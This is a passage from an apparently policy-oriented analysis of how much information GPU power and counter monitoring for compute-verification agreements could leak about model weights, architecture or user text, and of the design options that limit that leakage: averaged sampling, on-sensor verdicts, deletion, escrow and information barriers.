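The size of a recording limits what anyone can learn from it. A recording of *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so it can't identify a secret that needs more than *n* bits, however good the analysis. For example, the weights of a model with eight billion 16-bit weights take up 16 GB.

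Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds. If a verifier takes the nine NVML readings once a second and each is worth about 10 bits, one GPU produces

9 × 10 × 2,592,000 ≈ 233 million bits, or about 29 MB.

The same calculation gives very different totals for other kinds of monitoring.

| What the verifier keeps for one GPU | Total over 30 days | Compared with the 16 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Supply current, 200,000 16-bit samples a second | 1.04 TB | 65 times as large |
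| Supply current, 38,000 16-bit samples a second | 197 GB | 12 times as large |
| 30 features of four bytes each, every 5 seconds | 62 MB | 1/260 |
| Nine readings of 10 bits each, every second | 29 MB | 1/550 |
| One yes-or-no verdict every 5 seconds | 65 kB | 1/250,000 |

One GPU's counters would therefore need about 45 years to produce 16 GB, so they can't reveal all of this model's weights in a month. Data volume alone doesn't protect the weights from the current probe, even at the slowest rate that Gargiulo and Kulp tested. The protection in that case comes from the card smoothing the current and running thousands of operations at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

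The limit is less reassuring when many GPUs run the same model, because 550 of them would together produce 16 GB of readings in a month. Most of that data would be redundant, since the readings change slowly and depend on one another.

The secret may also be smaller than the whole model. A company that adapts an open model with LoRA might add only 3.4 million weights, or 6.8 MB, and *Kraken* notes that an attacker would need to extract only those. They would fit into 29 MB of readings, but the readings may not contain them. An A100 can do more than a hundred trillion operations in a second, so the effect of one weight on a one-second average must be tiny.

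Describing a model's architecture takes very little data. The longest network in Maia and colleagues' test had 514 steps of twelve possible types, and listing those types takes about 230 bytes. The layer sizes would add perhaps a few kilobytes. Hourly traffic figures for the month, at four bytes each, take up 2.9 kB. The architecture and the traffic figures would both fit into any of the recordings in the table, including the 65 kB of verdicts, so limiting the volume of data can't protect them.

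User text takes more bits than the nine counters record but fewer than the current probe does. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b has about 201,000 tokens, so one token takes up to 18 bits. A GPU that generates 1,000 tokens a second produces about 18,000 bits of text a second, or 200 times as much as the counters record. Compression might reduce the text to a quarter of that, which is still about 50 times too much. The probe's 3.2 million bits a second would be enough, even for the expert choices, which Nuriyev and Kulp estimate at no more than 206 bits per token. A single sensitive fact can take far fewer bits, such as the 7 needed to specify which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentions.

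None of these attacks recovered weights from GPU counters. Together with the limit on data volume, this is convincing evidence that coarse monitoring would not expose a large model's weights. It is much weaker evidence that the architecture is safe, because the MIT data show that architecture can affect coarse readings. *Hertzbleed* is also a reason for caution, since its attackers recovered complete encryption keys from small changes in a processor's clock speed. However, they could send specially chosen messages as often as they liked. A key also has only a few hundred bits, while the weights have more than 10¹¹, and an architecture is much closer in size to the key.

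Researchers in the attack studies chose their own sensors and targets, so their results give only indirect evidence about what a monitor's recordings would reveal. An independent team could test this directly by taking exactly the data a verifier would store and trying to recover the number of layers, the batch size and the number of requests. Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, which cover seventeen language models, would be a good start. The team could first measure how often a classifier identifies the model that produced a recording, then repeat the test at lower sampling rates.

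### Slower recordings

Sampling more slowly is the simplest way to reveal less. Maia and colleagues expect that rates below 47,000 samples a second would make short events, such as the quick functions between layers, hard to capture. At 38,000 samples a second, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost about two percentage points of accuracy. But this rate is so close to 47,000 that most of a network's structure would probably still be visible.

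A rate of about 200 samples a second might be a better compromise. In the earlier example of an eight-billion-weight model, a layer of the forward pass takes about 5 milliseconds. If each sample averages over 5 milliseconds, the steps within a layer blur together, but a 20-millisecond optimizer update still covers about four samples. A month of such recordings takes up about 1 GB, less than a tenth of the model's size. Nobody yet knows how well detection would work, because most of Gargiulo and Kulp's spectral features would disappear and they did not test rates this low.

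The recorder has to average the signal rather than just sample it less often. A training run repeats nearly the same pattern thousands of times, so if each sample catches the pattern at a slightly different point, someone can later combine the samples into a detailed picture of one repetition. An electronic filter in front of the recorder prevents this, and the operator can test the filter with ordinary laboratory instruments.

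A building meter that takes two readings a second reveals even less, because it measures the combined power of all the GPUs and averages out any changes within a layer. But the verifier can then detect only large runs with a common rhythm, and can't tell which GPUs took part.

### Releasing only the verdict

The verifier could also run the classifier inside the sensor, so that only its verdicts leave the device. This would take little computing power. At 38,000 samples a second, calculating the spectrum of a five-second window takes roughly 20 million operations, which a cheap processor can manage.

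The detection rate need not change, since the classifier can be the same, but the verifier loses the recordings it would use to check and improve the classifier. It can't find out whether an alarm came from training or from an unusual prefill service, and it can't run a better detector on last month's data. It may not notice a silent failure like the one in Kimpson's tests, so it would have to keep testing the sensor with known training jobs.

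The operator can't just trust the verdicts either. A verifier that writes the classifier could program it to raise false alarms in a pattern that encodes the network's architecture. At one verdict every five seconds, the 230-byte list of steps would take less than three hours to send. The operator will therefore want to inspect the classifier first, but knowing exactly how it works would help the operator look for ways to fool it.

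Less frequent reports would reduce this conflict. One verdict a day is only 30 bits a month, too few to encode much. The verifier would learn of a violation up to a day late and would not know what time it happened.

### Deleting the recordings

Deleting recordings protects the operator against future attacks as well as present ones. A recording that seems harmless today might reveal more in five years, once researchers have better methods, and someone might steal a verifier's archive in the meantime.

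Deletion doesn't affect the first verdict, but it removes the evidence for it. If the operator disputes an alarm, neither side can re-examine the signal. The operator also has no good way to confirm that the verifier has deleted every copy of data that has left the building.

A signature check makes deletion harder because it compares new signals with stored recordings of the declared work. Inspectors know which program produced each recording, which makes the recordings ideal for an attacker to practise on. The verifier could store only the features of each window instead of the full recordings. Kimpson's reference had 1,020 windows, which would take about 120 kB at 30 four-byte numbers per window. But the features describe the signal's rhythm and spectrum, and may still depend on the architecture.

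A possible compromise is to store the raw recordings on the operator's premises for a few months, encrypted so that opening them requires keys from both the operator and the verifier. The sensor would send the verifier only a hash of each recording, which would let the verifier detect any later change. If an alarm led to a dispute, the two sides could open the relevant few minutes together. The operator could still destroy the recordings or refuse to open them, so the agreement would have to specify the consequences.

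### Information barriers

Information barriers for warhead inspection also release only a verdict, and they keep the detector and its computer in a closed housing. The host country must be confident that nothing else gets out, and the inspectors must be confident that the result is genuine.

One way to satisfy both sides is to agree on a design, build more copies than necessary and let the inspectors choose some at random to take apart. They generally can't examine the copy that has measured a warhead, because it may have stored secret data. With GPU sensors, the verifier might receive 20 copies and take ten apart. If the operator had tampered with two of the 20, the verifier would have a 76% chance of finding at least one of them. With only one tampered copy, the chance would be 50%.

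A barrier for GPUs would be harder to build than one for warheads, because the sensor would have to work for months and both sides would have to approve every new reference recording. The method also has to be simple enough for both sides to check. The Trusted Radiation Identification System compares only 16 numbers, while Kimpson's detector uses 500 decision trees. A barrier that tested only for the dip during the optimizer update would be easier to inspect but would miss any training in which the dip was too short or shallow to detect.

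False alarms are also harder to resolve behind a barrier. If the only output is a red light, the verifier has to accept the operator's explanation or ask for something more intrusive, such as a review of the code.
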